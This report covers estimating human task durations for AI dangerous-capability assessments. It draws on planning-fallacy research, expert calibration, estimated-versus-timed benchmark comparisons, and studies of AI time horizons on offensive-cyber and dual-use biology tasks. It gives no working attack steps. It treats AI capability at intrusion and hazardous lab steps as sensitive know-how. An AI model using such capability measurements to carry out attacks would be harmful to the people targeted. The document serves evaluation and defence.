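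Scoring could even give the most weight to the wrong person. Suppose a panel includes a laboratory technician and a former weapons inspector. The technician gets nearly all the weight for predicting the duration of routine laboratory work very well, but has never seen a clandestine project. The inspector is out of practice at the bench but knows how much secrecy slows people down. The assessor can reduce this problem by splitting the estimate, as she did for the stand-in task, and using performance weights for the hours of ordinary technique, which the seeds resemble, and equal weights for the secrecy and poor-feedback multipliers, which the seeds don't test.

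The problem is less severe in computer security, where companies pay people to do much of the relevant work. Sommestad, Holm and Ekstedt used the classical model to estimate how much effort a professional tester needs to find a previously unknown weakness in a software product. They considered 16 kinds of project, which differed in which of four security measures were in place. Combined, the experts' answers implied that two weeks of testing would give at least an even chance of finding a severe weakness for each kind of project, and that one ordinary working week would give a 95% chance for some kinds. Holm, Ekstedt and Sommestad (2013) asked a similar question about web applications in *Effort Estimates on Web Application Vulnerability Discovery*. An evaluator could check estimates like these by timing testers on products whose owners had agreed, and could use the results as seeds for estimates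 about live intrusions.

### Choosing the seeds

No choice of seeds can prove that skill carries over, but some choices make it more likely.

1. Seeds should ask for working hours, under the same conditions as the question sheet, so that they test the same kind of judgment.

2. They should need the same skills as the hazardous step, and some should be tasks where attempts often failed or people had to wait to find out whether they had worked. They should also cover similar lengths. Ten one-hour tasks are a poor test for someone who will estimate a three-week step.

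3. The experts must not know the answers or be able to look them up. An organiser could ask experts to predict the first-solve times of competition challenges, but the ones that Murray and colleagues used in SaferAI's pilot come from a public benchmark, so new or unpublished timings are safer. Famous historical projects have the same problem, and their records may not be precise enough either. The Nth Country Experiment's three person-years, for example, is too rough a figure to score anyone on.

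4. The question should ask for the recorded result. If three people completed a task and their times varied as much as those of METR's baseliners, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying typical time extends a factor of 2.4 in each direction. An expert who knew the typical time exactly could still appear to be wrong. Asking her to predict the geometric mean of those three times gives the question a definite answer, and she can allow for chance in her range.

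5. Ten seeds is a sensible minimum. Clemen thought that the model probably needs more than ten, according to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), which also points out that each extra seed takes up the experts' time. Ten seeds would raise the assessor's 24 questions to 34, well over a day's work. Small numbers of seeds reveal only large errors. In Calleo's simulations, even 30 independent seeds exposed an expert whose ranges were 65% of the correct width only about two-thirds of the time.

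6. The seeds should come from different laboratories, groups of people and years. If all ten tasks come from one trial whose participants happened to be slow, every expert will look too optimistic for the same reason.

The last rule conflicts with the second because the tasks most like the hazardous step are often like one another too. Calleo measured the effect in three published studies, two on political violence and terrorism and one on oil and economic growth. Their 18 to 21 seeds carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, though the figures depend on how one models the connections between them.

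To adjust for this, the assessor can replace $N$ in the calibration formula with the effective number of seeds. If the ten seeds in the example were equivalent to only five independent ones, A's score would rise from 0.68 to 0.86 and B's from 0.0003 to 0.02, because fewer independent seeds provide weaker evidence against either expert. Without a cut-off, B's share of the weight would rise from 0.2% to about 13%.

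Before using the weights, the assessor should check whether anyone on the panel scored well. In the larger of the two studies of violence, all 15 experts whom Calleo analysed had calibration scores below 0.001, yet the standard method gave one of them 98% of the weight. Adjusting for related seeds raised the scores, but the panel was still poorly calibrated. Colson and Cooke found that performance weights had a larger advantage when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.05. If nobody scores that high, the assessor can average the distributions with equal weights and report that the panel did badly on the seeds.

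## How people misjudge durations: the planning-fallacy evidence

If a panel does badly on its seeds, the assessor will want to know whether its estimates for the hazardous steps are more likely to be too short or too long. Psychologists have studied such errors for decades, mostly by asking people when they will finish their own work.

In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky distinguished two ways of predicting how long a task will take. Someone who takes the *inside view* thinks through the parts of the task in order and how long each should take. Someone who takes the *outside view* considers how long similar tasks took. A technician could estimate a laboratory step by imagining the work from setting up to checking the result, or by looking up how long her last ten jobs of that kind took. The inside view tends to leave out problems, because few people imagine a mislabelled sample or a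 broken machine.

People tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, even when similar past tasks ran late. Kahneman and Tversky called this the *planning fallacy*. *Backward planning*, a later paper, lists studies that found the same error across a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks.

### Five studies of students

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) reported the best-known tests in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*. They began by telephoning 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis. Each student gave three dates for handing it in: a best guess, one assuming everything went as well as possible, and one assuming everything went as badly as possible. The course coordinator recorded when the theses arrived.

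The students' best guesses averaged 33.9 days, but their theses took an average of 55.5. Even their worst-case predictions averaged 48.6 days, and fewer than half of the students finished by their own worst-case date. These averages leave out four students who hadn't finished two semesters later, so the real overrun was larger.

In the second study, 104 students each named a school project and a personal task, such as fixing a bicycle, that they meant to finish within a week. They were 74% sure, on average, of finishing the school project by the time they predicted, but only 37% did. Half of the students knew the researchers would check their accuracy. Their predictions were just as optimistic as the others', which suggests that the students believed their predictions.

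In the third study, students said their thoughts aloud while making their predictions, and 71% of those thoughts were about how the work would go. Only 3% were about possible problems, and 7% were about past work, nearly all of it work that had gone well. When asked, most of the students could remember being late. But they gave more temporary and specific reasons for their own lateness than for a friend's, which made it easier to think it wouldn't happen again.

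The fourth study tested a remedy. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a computer tutorial to finish within one or two weeks, and the computer recorded when they finished. One group only predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. A third group did the same, then worked out when they would finish if this assignment went the same way, and described how that could happen.

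The table gives the results as an *overrun ratio*, the actual time divided by the predicted time, so a ratio above 1 means the prediction was too short. The last row comes from a fifth study, in which other students predicted when members of the first group would finish.

| Prediction | Predicted (days) | Actual (days) | Overrun ratio | Average miss in either direction (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
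| Thesis, best guess | 33.9 | 55.5 | 1.6 | 22.6 |
| Thesis, worst case | 48.6 | 55.5 | 1.1 | 23.2 |
| School projects | 5.8 | 10.7 | 1.8 | 5.6 |
| Personal tasks | 5.0 | 9.2 | 1.8 | 5.8 |
| Tutorial, no prompt | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Tutorial, recalled past work | 5.3 | 6.3 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Tutorial, applied past work to this task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Tutorial, predicted by an observer | 8.5 | 6.8 | 0.8 | 2.7 |

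Remembering past work made almost no difference to students' predictions until they had to apply it to the current task. Applying it removed the bias, but individual predictions were as far off as before because some were now too long. Worst-case thinking had the same effect on the thesis predictions. An assessor who asks her panel to think about past delays might therefore correct the panel's average without making any single expert more accurate. That would still help, because averaging alone can't remove an error the experts all share.

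These ratios are hard to apply to hazardous steps because much of the overrun was probably delay before and between periods of work, which the question sheet leaves out. The tutorial took about one hour of work, but the students finished it almost a week after getting it, so they were predicting when they would get around to it. In the second study, the dates when students finished their school projects followed the deadlines closely (a correlation of 0.82), but their predicted dates hardly did (0.23). An assessor who multiplied an estimate of working hours by 1.8 would therefore be correcting largely for students' delays in starting and resuming work.

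### Predictions of working time

*Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018) is a better guide to working time. It draws on their systematic review of earlier studies, which found no general tendency to predict too little time or too much. The average error was typically 20% to 30%. Predictions for laboratory tasks were unbiased on average, and those for small software jobs were unbiased or slightly too long. Software projects of at least 100 working hours had a median overrun of about 20%.

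Software records are useful because most of the estimates in them come from people. Jørgensen, in *A Review of Studies on Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort*, found that expert judgment was the most common way of estimating software projects. But the records cover only projects that went ahead, and projects with optimistic estimates are more likely to go ahead. A client who always hires the lowest bidder will see overruns even if the bids are right on average. When 35 software companies bid for the same project in one study, the 17 that had taken part in a preliminary study of the project bid about 70% more, on average, than the rest, so a client choosing the lowest bid could easily have hired one of the companies that knew least about the work.

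In a risk assessment, nobody bids to carry out the hazardous steps, so this source of optimism should mostly disappear. But the assessor could reintroduce it by accident. If she estimates twelve steps and reports the three with the shortest estimates as the ones an AI system could take over, she is more likely to have picked steps whose estimates are too short by chance.

Michael Roy, Nicholas Christenfeld and Craig McKenzie (2005) argued that people underestimate durations because they remember past tasks as shorter than they were, so even a prediction based on experience can be too short. Kahneman and Tversky had instead attributed underestimates to people neglecting their past experience. If Roy and colleagues are right, asking an expert to recall similar jobs won't help much, and she needs written records of how long they took.

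Buehler and colleagues' results don't settle whether the memory account is right. Their students remembered usually finishing about a day before the deadline but finished the tutorial several days before it, so relying on memory would have made their predictions too long. But the students were remembering finishing dates, and the memory account is about how long people remember tasks taking.

### Short tasks and long tasks

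People often say that we overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones. Part of this pattern comes from how researchers decide which tasks are long.

Suppose ten people do the same job and all expect it to take 10 hours, but some finish in 6 hours and others need 16. If a researcher sorts the jobs by actual time, the "long" ones were underestimated and the "short" ones overestimated. Now suppose the job always takes 10 hours but people's estimates range from 6 to 16. If the researcher sorts by estimate, the "long" jobs were overestimated instead of underestimated, and both results come from chance.

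Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen compared 13 studies. All seven that sorted tasks by actual time or cost found greater underestimation of larger tasks, while those that sorted by estimate found little or no such difference. Shape of Code's *What is known about software effort estimation in 2024* (2024) reports that in nearly all the datasets of short in-house software tasks, people underestimated the short tasks and overestimated the long ones. Sorting by estimate would produce that result, though the pattern may have other causes.

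Experimenters can avoid the problem by choosing the size of the task themselves. Roy and Christenfeld (2008) asked people how long they would take to count stacks of paper, and predictions were more optimistic for the larger stacks. In another experiment that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe, people reproduced intervals of about a second or less by pressing a key. They made an 847-millisecond interval too short when it was the longest in the session, and too long when it was the shortest. People seem to pull their answers towards the middle of the range they have been working with, which is a sensible response to uncertainty and can make answers more accurate on average.

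A panel that estimates twelve steps lasting from an hour to three weeks may overestimate the shortest steps and underestimate the longest, though this is an inference from much shorter tasks. This pattern doesn't justify lengthening the panel's longest estimates, because the assessor can sort the steps only by their estimates. A three-week estimate may be the longest on her list because the step is long or because the expert guessed too high.

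### Outside observers

Buehler and colleagues' fifth study tested whether people are less optimistic about others than about themselves. They gave each of 123 new students information about one student from the unprompted tutorial group, including the deadline and that student's own prediction. Some observers also saw the student's thoughts while predicting, some saw how close to deadlines the student usually finished, and some saw both.

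The students predicted they would take 5.5 days and took 6.8, while the observers predicted 8.5. The observers' predictions were off by an average of 2.7 days, compared with 1.8 for the students', though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Nearly half of the observers mentioned the student's past record while predicting, compared with 2% of the students. But even observers who saw only the student's thoughts predicted 8.0 days. More than half of them mentioned possible problems, compared with only a tenth of the students.

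The essay *Planning Fallacy* gives the popular advice to ask an experienced outsider how long similar projects took, and to believe the answer however long it sounds. That works if the outsider knows the times and the projects are similar. In the tutorial study, the observers were too pessimistic partly because the students finished sooner than they usually did. Buehler and colleagues expected observers to be too optimistic when someone finishes later than usual.

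Observer pessimism is also much less clear for working time than for finishing dates. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe an experiment in which people predicted how long it would take them, or the average person, to build a computer stand. The two kinds of prediction were equally accurate and equally biased. In several software studies, developers predicted their own hours more accurately than other people's, and no more optimistically. An assessor therefore can't assume her panel will be cautious just because someone else would do the work.

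### Experts judging beginners

A specialist predicting a stranger's work may find the task so easy that she underestimates how hard it is for someone new to it. This error doesn't arise when people predict their own work.

In 1999, when many people had not yet used a mobile phone, Pamela Hinds asked people with different amounts of experience to predict how long a beginner with detailed instructions would need to learn mobile phone tasks such as saving and erasing a voicemail message. OpenSesame's *Want To Share Your Expertise?*, an article for online course creators, reports that the more expert people were, the more they underestimated the beginners' times. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen summarise what appears to be the same experiment, and add that people with intermediate experience were more realistic than the experts. They suggest that the intermediate group may have remembered the difficulties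 of learning better.

Hinds tried two ways of correcting the experts, asking them to recall when they had learned to use the phone and giving them a list of problems that beginners often have. According to OpenSesame, neither worked. The experts had divided the process into as many steps as the beginners did, so they had misjudged how hard each step was rather than forgotten steps. Listing the parts of a task, which lengthened people's estimates in the experiments described earlier, may therefore do little to correct this error.

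A related error affects estimates of what other people know. In *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge*, participants studied trivia questions over several rounds and estimated what percentage of novices would know each answer. Their estimates got worse as they learned the answers themselves. The question sheet for step X also asks for a number of people out of 100, so its format doesn't prevent the error. Warnings may not help either, since Pohl and Hell found in 1996 that telling people about the bias didn't reduce it.

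Experience doesn't always shorten estimates. Among the 35 software companies, those with experience of similar projects bid about 60% more than the rest, probably because they knew about work the others had missed. Those companies were estimating a complicated project they would carry out themselves, whereas Hinds's experts were predicting how long beginners would take on a simple task.

Familiarity can also shorten people's estimates of how long they will take to do something themselves. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report that pianists overestimated the time they would need by 48% for pieces they had recently learned and by 11% for pieces they knew well, but underestimated it by 19% for pieces they knew extremely well. One explanation is that people think of familiar work in a few large chunks and overlook the details. The pianists' predictions still became more accurate overall as they got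 to know a piece.

These results affect who should be on the panel, because someone who learned the technique a year or two ago may judge a newcomer's time better than the leading specialist. Hinds warned that even teachers may not be the best judges of how long students need, so the assessor should ask a teacher for class records as well as an opinion.

The person on the question sheet has five years' experience in the field but is new to the step. Specialists should misjudge that person's time by less than they would a beginner's, because the gap in experience is smaller, though nobody has measured this for hazardous work. In the wet-lab trial, specialists and superforecasters overestimated how many novices would complete the core tasks, as Hinds's result would suggest. But those forecasts were of success rates, not durations, and the organisers underestimated the novices at growing cells.

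### Ranges that are too narrow

The evidence about ranges is more consistent than the evidence about best guesses. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe students who gave a minimum and a maximum time for a programming assignment. The students were supposed to be 98% sure that the true time would fall within their range, but for 43% of them it fell outside.

In another experiment, software professionals estimated how long a project would take, first alone and then in teams, by giving ranges they were 90% sure would contain the actual time. Only 10% of the individual ranges and 40% of the team ranges did. Everyone was estimating the same project, so much of the failure could be because that project was unusually slow. It took about 2,400 hours. The designers had expected an average of 1,260 hours and the developers 660, so the people with the most technical knowledge made the least accurate estimates.

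People give narrow ranges partly because they have little feeling for what "90% sure" means. When researchers asked four groups for 99%, 90%, 75% and 50% ranges, all four gave ranges of about the same width. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen suggest, as a rule of thumb for software, that the range between a person's minimum and maximum contains the true time in 50% to 70% of cases, whatever confidence level the person is asked for.

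Another reason is that wide ranges make an estimator look incompetent. Software managers read about two developers who gave ranges meant to be right 90% of the time. The first developer's wide ranges were right 80% of the time, and the second's narrow ranges 60% of the time. Most managers preferred the second developer and thought that developer knew more about the task.

It can help to give people a range and ask how likely the true time is to fall within it, instead of asking them for the range. This greatly reduced overconfidence for wide ranges but not for narrow ones. Developers thought there was at least a 60% chance that a project would come within 10% of its estimate, but only 15% of projects did. The question sheet also supplies the hours and asks for the chances, though as counts of people, so it may share some of the advantage.

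Feedback improves people's time estimates slowly. Software professionals gave 90% ranges for 30 tasks that other developers had already completed, and learned the true time after each one. Their ranges contained 64% of the true times for the first ten tasks, 70% for the next ten and 81% for the last ten. This study is one of the closest matches to the assessor's panel, because the professionals were judging other people's work. A specialist who never learns how long hazardous steps take is unlikely to improve.

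Suppose her 90% range for a step is 2 to 8 hours, and that ranges like hers contain the true time only 64% of the time. If her errors are log-normal and centred on 4 hours, a range with a true 90% chance of containing the time would be about 1.2 to 14 hours. For an AI system with a four-hour horizon and a $\beta$ of 1, the predicted chance of success would run from 22% to 78%, rather than the 33% to 67% implied by her original range.

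Observers can judge the uncertainty of another person's estimates very well when they have a record of that person's past estimates and actual times. In one experiment, developers saw how another developer's estimates had compared with the actual times on three tasks, then judged how uncertain that person's next two estimates were. Their judgments were highly accurate, while developers who did the work themselves were strongly overconfident. The assessor can give her panel a similar record for harmless tasks but not for the hazardous step.

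### Which errors carry over to a stranger's hazardous task

A specialist on the panel isn't planning her own work, and she has no deadline or past lateness to explain away. This should remove several causes of the planning fallacy, but she still takes an inside view. Asked about an unfamiliar step, she may well picture herself doing it and assume that it goes smoothly. In one software study, having professionals estimate the time under ideal conditions before the most likely time raised their estimates of the most likely time by 30% and made them more realistic. The four-number format may have some of the same benefit because specialists give the lowest number of hours first.

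The specialist's motives also differ from those of people predicting their own times. When experimenters paid people for folding paper quickly, the participants predicted shorter times but didn't work any faster. A specialist has no reason to promise speed on a stranger's behalf, though she may still have a stake in how serious the threat looks. Paying her for accuracy might not help, because the evidence conflicts. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* concludes from earlier experiments that such payments reduce the bias, but Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe an experiment in which people who could earn up to $4 for an accurate prediction gave longer and less accurate predictions than an unpaid group.

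| Cause of error | What to expect from a specialist judging a stranger | Measured or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Imagining that the work goes smoothly | Weaker but still present, making estimates too short | Inferred; student observers thought of more problems than the people doing the task |
| Explaining away one's own late work | Disappears | Inferred from how students explained their own and their friends' lateness |
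| Putting work off until a deadline | Disappears if the question asks for working hours | Follows from the definition |
| Wanting to finish quickly or win a contract | Disappears, but a stake in the threat may replace it | Inferred |
| Remembering past work as shorter than it was | Remains if she relies on memory | Inferred |
| Pulling answers towards the middle | Remains; short steps too long and long steps too short | Measured on very short tasks, inferred for long ones |
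| Finding the task too easy to see a newcomer's difficulties | Appears, making estimates too short | Measured for beginners using phones, inferred for hazardous steps |
| Observers' pessimism | Uncertain | Measured for finishing dates; not found for building a computer stand |
| Ranges that are too narrow | Remains | Measured for software, including other people's work; inferred for hazardous steps |

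If the assessor has a beginner in mind, these findings give some reason to think that the specialists' estimates are too short, which would make the AI system's chance of success look too high. The findings don't show whether estimates for an experienced professional who is new to the step are more likely to be too short or too long.

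## Where evaluators have both an estimate and a timed result

AI evaluators have sometimes estimated how long a harmless task takes and then timed experienced people who were new to it. A specialist makes a similar estimate when she judges how long a hazardous step would take someone new to it, though nobody can then time that person. An assessor can therefore probably learn more about her panel's likely errors from these comparisons than from studies of students and their deadlines. But there are few such comparisons, and the two best documented cover only sixteen tasks.

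### Software repairs

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used test of whether AI systems can fix reported faults in large open-source programs. Contractors estimated how long each fix would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. They chose from four ranges: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and over four hours.

Kwa and colleagues used these tasks to check METR's time-horizon results. They needed a single time for each group, so they took the geometric mean of its shortest and longest times. This gives 120 minutes for "one to four hours" and 3.9 minutes for the shortest group, which runs from 1 to 15 minutes. They then checked the labels with seven timed attempts on six of the tasks.

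METR's baseliners took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on the four tasks from the shortest group, with a geometric mean of 32.9 minutes. They took between two and three hours on each of the two tasks from the one-to-four-hour group, with an average of 131.6 minutes. The overrun ratio is therefore 8.4 for the short tasks and 1.1 for the long ones.

The ratio of 8.4 exaggerates the contractors' error, because none of them wrote down 3.9 minutes. If they had expected all four tasks to take 15 minutes, the group's maximum, the ratio would be 2.2. They were still wrong about three of the four tasks. They were right about both of the longer tasks, but that is fairly easy when the top of the range is four times the bottom.

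The contractors also pictured an engineer who knew the code a little, whereas the baseliners had never seen it. METR's contractors had lost an hour or more to this unfamiliarity on small repairs that maintainers finished in minutes. A fixed loss like that matters much more on a short task. Adding half an hour to each label gives 34 minutes and 150 minutes, not far from the 33 and 132 that METR measured. The contractors may therefore have judged the repair work quite well but been asked about the wrong person, though six tasks are too few to tell.

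Using the SWE-bench Verified labels, the time horizons of AI systems doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the short labels partly explain this, because they shrink the horizons of weaker systems, which solve mostly easy tasks. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks, while o1, a stronger system, had horizons of 51 and 39 minutes. But the two sets of tasks differ in other ways, and only six AI systems had results on SWE-bench Verified, so the labels may not explain the whole difference in doubling time.

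### Financial models

*FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared estimates with times for much longer work. Its 25 tasks each ask for a complete financial model, a large spreadsheet that projects a company's finances from its public filings. A finance professional who had worked in investment banking and helped design the tasks estimated that each would take 8 to 16 hours, with an average of 12.5. Analysts with two to five years' experience, who had not seen the tasks before, then completed ten of them in an average of 18.3 hours each.

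That is an overrun ratio of about 1.5. Krumdick and colleagues call it a 31% underestimate because they divide the difference by the actual time rather than the estimate. The 12.5-hour estimate covers all 25 tasks and the 18.3-hour actual time covers only ten, but those ten include two of each type, so the mix of work is the same.

The average hides large differences between the types. The ratios below divide the average of the two times by the midpoint of the estimate.

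| Type of financial model | Estimated hours | Timed hours | Overrun ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger of two companies | 12–16 | 17, 20 | 1.3 |
| Three linked financial statements | 13–16 | 35, 35 | 2.4 |
| Buyout funded with debt | 11–15 | 19, 21 | 1.5 |
| Company's ability to repay a lender | 10–12 | 6.5, 7.5 | 0.6 |
| Value from future cash flows | 8–10 | 11, 11 | 1.2 |

The two three-statement models account for about two-thirds of the extra hours, and without them the ratio falls to 1.2. None of the ten times fell inside the estimated range for its type, so an assessor who had used those ranges as her low and high figures would have been wrong in every case. The ranges may, however, reflect differences between tasks rather than the estimator's uncertainty.

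Krumdick and colleagues discussed the gap with the analysts and give four reasons for it:

- The estimator had assumed an efficient expert using a familiar way of working.
- The analysts had to follow someone else's detailed marking scheme, which added work.
- The analysts had built the buyout models before the lender models. Much of the logic is the same, so the lender models went quickly.
- Some tasks asked for extras, such as a slide presentation, or for more detailed forecasts than others.

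The first reason is likely to apply to any panel of specialists. The second comes from the exercise itself, since an attacker would have no marking scheme to follow. The third casts doubt on the table's one overestimate, because analysts who came to the lender models fresh would probably have needed longer. An assessor who times several stand-in tasks can avoid this problem by giving them to different people or varying their order.

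Two other features of the study may have affected the overrun. The analysts had agreed not to use their usual plug-ins and automation, to match the AI systems' conditions, and this probably slowed them down. The clock also stopped when they handed in their work, whether or not it was good enough. Their models scored 77% on average, and the graders thought that one would be quicker to rebuild than to repair. The overrun would have been larger if the analysts had continued until every model was acceptable.

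Estimates can also be too long. The same paper's comparison of benchmarks lists APEX-Agents, a set of 480 realistic multi-step tasks, with an estimated average of 1.8 hours and an actual average of 1.4, an overrun ratio of 0.8. The comparison gives only averages, so individual estimates could have been much further off in both directions.

### A second-hand figure for METR's estimates

The most relevant comparison would be between METR's own estimates and its baseliners' times, since METR's horizons are calculated from both. Barry, a statistician who does some work with METR, mentioned such a comparison in an online comment. He believed somebody had told him that, for some tasks with both an estimate and timed results, only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the average timed result.

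This is hearsay, and Barry presents it that way. He doesn't name the person, give the number of tasks, or say whether the estimates were usually too short or too long. METR's public data don't seem to offer a way to check the claim because, according to Barry, each task's length is labeled as either timed or estimated.

Barry's 60% can at least be compared with METR's published view that about 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. If the errors are log-normal and centred on the truth, 69% are within a factor of three. But the timed results are noisy too, because baseliners differ so much from one another. The share of estimates expected to fall within a factor of three of the timed result is therefore lower, at 65% when that result is the average of three baseliners and 59% when it comes from only one. Barry's 60% is close to these figures, which makes the remark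 more believable, but both his number and METR's may come from the same people's impressions.

If the 60% is right and a METR-style estimate for a step is four hours, there is a 60% chance that the timed result would be between 1.3 and 12 hours. For an AI system with a four-hour horizon and a $\beta$ of 1, the predicted chance of success is 75% at 1.3 hours and 25% at 12 hours.

Someone had also completed the tasks the remark was based on, but no one has completed most of the tasks METR has to estimate, and those are probably harder to judge.

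Errors of this size can distort a horizon even when they average out to zero. They make human time seem less predictive of AI success than it is, which flattens the fitted curve and shortens the 80% horizon. Barry built his own version of METR's model and calculated horizons only from tasks with timed results. His 80% horizons for the leading systems were about twice METR's. He thinks the choice of tasks explains some of the difference, since his 50% horizons were often higher as well.

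### Two studies of hacking tasks

Peters (2025) applied METR's method to computer intrusion in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, which he called a rough research note. He used 552 tasks, from commands that take a second to a competition challenge that took 25 hours. Only 40 of the tasks had human times from competition records, and those were first-solve times. He timed some of the very shortest tasks himself and estimated the rest of that group.

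For the other 312 tasks, Peters estimated times for a few by hand, asked an AI model to estimate more, reviewed its answers and repeated the process. He used the 40 first-solve times as reference points for the competition challenges among them. Peters is a software engineer rather than a security professional, and he needed more help from the AI model as the tasks got longer and more complex. He had hoped to collect solve times from old competition websites, but most of the pages were missing or inaccessible.

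The best AI systems had a 50% horizon of six minutes, about a tenth of what METR had found for software. Peters agreed with a commenter that the first-solve times could explain much of the gap. Under the earlier formula, the fastest of 100 teams takes 14% of the median time. If every time in the study were too short by that factor, the horizon would rise from six minutes to about 43. But hacking may also be harder for AI systems than software is, because a single wrong step can ruin an attack and give little sign of what went wrong. Peters also allowed each system only one attempt per task and at most 25 actions.

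For a follow-up, Peters planned to pay a security expert for time estimates and reconcile them with first-solve times. According to his *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, the project grew into the first publication of Lyptus Research, a nonprofit he helped set up, and drew on a study with ten security practitioners. In a recruitment notice, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, Lyptus Research asked professionals to contribute real-world time data on tasks that matched their skills.

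Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, describes the result as 291 tasks with "completion transcripts and time estimates calibrated by 10 offensive cybersecurity professionals". It is unclear from this how many tasks have both a professional's estimate and a timed completion. Neither Clark nor The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives an overrun ratio. Lyptus has released its data, so anyone could calculate the ratio for tasks with both an estimate and a timed completion. Until someone does, the study is better evidence about AI systems than about the accuracy of estimates.

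The best systems in the Lyptus study had a horizon of 3.2 hours, 32 times as long as in Peters's first study. It is tempting to credit the professionals' better timing, but several other things changed:

- The AI systems were newer. Lyptus found that horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The best systems in the two studies came out less than a year apart, so this trend would account for about a fourfold increase at most.
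- Lyptus added two sets of tasks based on real weaknesses in real software.
- The amount of text that a system may process on each task matters a great deal. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex went from a horizon of 3.1 hours to 10.5 when its limit rose from two million tokens (short pieces of text) to ten million. The human times were the same in both cases.

GPT-2, a 2019 model, offers a fairer comparison because it was the same model in both studies. Counting back from six minutes in mid-2025 and halving the horizon every five months, as Peters's trend implies, gives GPT-2 a horizon of a small fraction of a second. Lyptus put it at about 30 seconds. AI progress can't explain that difference, so the human times, the tasks or the way of testing must have changed the result a great deal. Both studies also tested o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so scoring one set of their results against both sets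 of human times would show how much the timing alone contributed.

AISI could directly compare estimates with measured times for hacking by asking experts to estimate how long the tasks it has already timed take, without showing them the times. Its account of its narrow cyber suite doesn't include this comparison.

### Time limits and forecasts of AI's effect

Some studies produce figures that resemble an estimate paired with a timed result but measure something else. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little biology experience difficult computer-based problems, some with AI models and some without. Participants used a timer and could spend up to 13 hours on the most involved tasks. A limit like that reflects how much time the organisers considered ample, rather than how long they expected the task to take,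 so dividing the hours used by the hours allowed would not give an overrun ratio. The study's main result was that accuracy was about four times higher with AI.

Part of its design would still be useful for timing stand-in tasks. Zhang and colleagues had participants record their best answer at regular intervals. With such a record, an evaluator can see when a person first had the right answer, as well as when they stopped working. If someone solves a problem in two hours and spends three more checking it, an expert's estimate of the task's length could refer to either the two hours or the full five.

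METR's 2025 trial of AI coding tools compared how long software developers took with and without the tools. Barry, who advised on the statistics, recalls that outside forecasters predicted a substantial speed-up, but the developers were slower with the tools. The organisers had told the forecasters that 25% of the developers had used the main tool, Cursor, before. The real figure was 44%, so the forecasters' error can't be due to expecting more experienced users.

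The forecasters were predicting how much AI would change the duration of the work. Someone can get that wrong even if she knows exactly how long the work takes without AI, while an expert whose estimates are all half the true length would still get the percentage change right. The trial therefore gives the assessor a reason to ask separately about unaided human time and the effect of AI assistance, but it doesn't show how to correct estimates of unaided time.

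### Size, direction and spread

| Comparison | Who estimated | Who did the work | Tasks timed | Overrun ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, under 15 minutes | Contractors picturing an engineer who knew the code a little | METR baseliners new to the code | 4 | 8.4 from the 3.9-minute label; at least 2.2 from the group's upper limit |
| SWE-bench Verified, 1 to 4 hours | The same | The same | 2 | 1.1 |
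| FrontierFinance | One finance professional who helped design the tasks | Analysts with 2 to 5 years' experience | 10 | 1.5; from 0.6 to 2.4 by type |
| APEX-Agents | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated; 480 in the set | 0.8 |
| METR's estimates, as Barry heard | METR | METR baseliners | Unknown | Direction unknown; 60% of estimates within a factor of 3 |

The estimates for tasks longer than an hour were fairly good on average, with overrun ratios between 0.8 and 1.5. The 20% median overrun on large software projects is in the same range. The estimates for very short repairs were much worse, but hazardous steps that take a few minutes are unlikely to determine the result of a risk assessment.

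The estimates were more often too short than too long. Of the sixteen tasks in the two documented comparisons, eleven took longer than the top of the estimated range, three fell within it and two took less time than the bottom. This is limited evidence of optimism because the estimates came from only two groups. In both comparisons, the people doing the work also had a handicap that the estimator may not have allowed for, such as unfamiliar code or a ban on their usual tools. The bias will probably be weaker if the assessor's question sheet states these conditions.

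The errors on individual tasks matter more than the average error. Suppose a panel estimates that a step takes 20 hours. Multiplying by 1.5 to correct for the average error gives 30 hours, which lowers the chance of success for an AI system with a four-hour horizon from 17% to 12%. If the estimate is off by a factor of three, the true length could be about 7 hours or 60, and the chance of success 37% or 6%. If Barry's figure is right, four estimates in ten are off by more than a factor of three.

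All of the documented tasks were computer work that somebody finished, and the longest took 35 hours. The assessor has no timed result to compare with a panel's estimate for a three-week laboratory step. Even if she ran such a comparison, it would leave out people who gave up on the step.

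## Using AI models to estimate human time

If an assessor can't time a step and can't find enough people who know the work, she could use AI models to estimate how long the step takes a person. She can infer the duration from how often AI systems succeed at the step, or ask a language model to estimate the hours. Both methods cost far less than hiring baseliners or specialists.

### Inferring human time from AI success

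METR takes the human duration of each task as known and uses it to calculate an AI system's time horizon. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, reverse this calculation. They start with the systems' passes and failures and work back to the human durations:

1. They collect pass-or-fail results for many AI systems on many tasks. Their data covered 51% of the possible pairs, across METR's suite and four other benchmarks.
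2. They fit a difficulty for every task and an ability for every system, choosing the values that best explain the results.
3. On METR's tasks, which have human times, they fit a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time.
4. For a task with no human time, they use the line to convert its difficulty into a duration.

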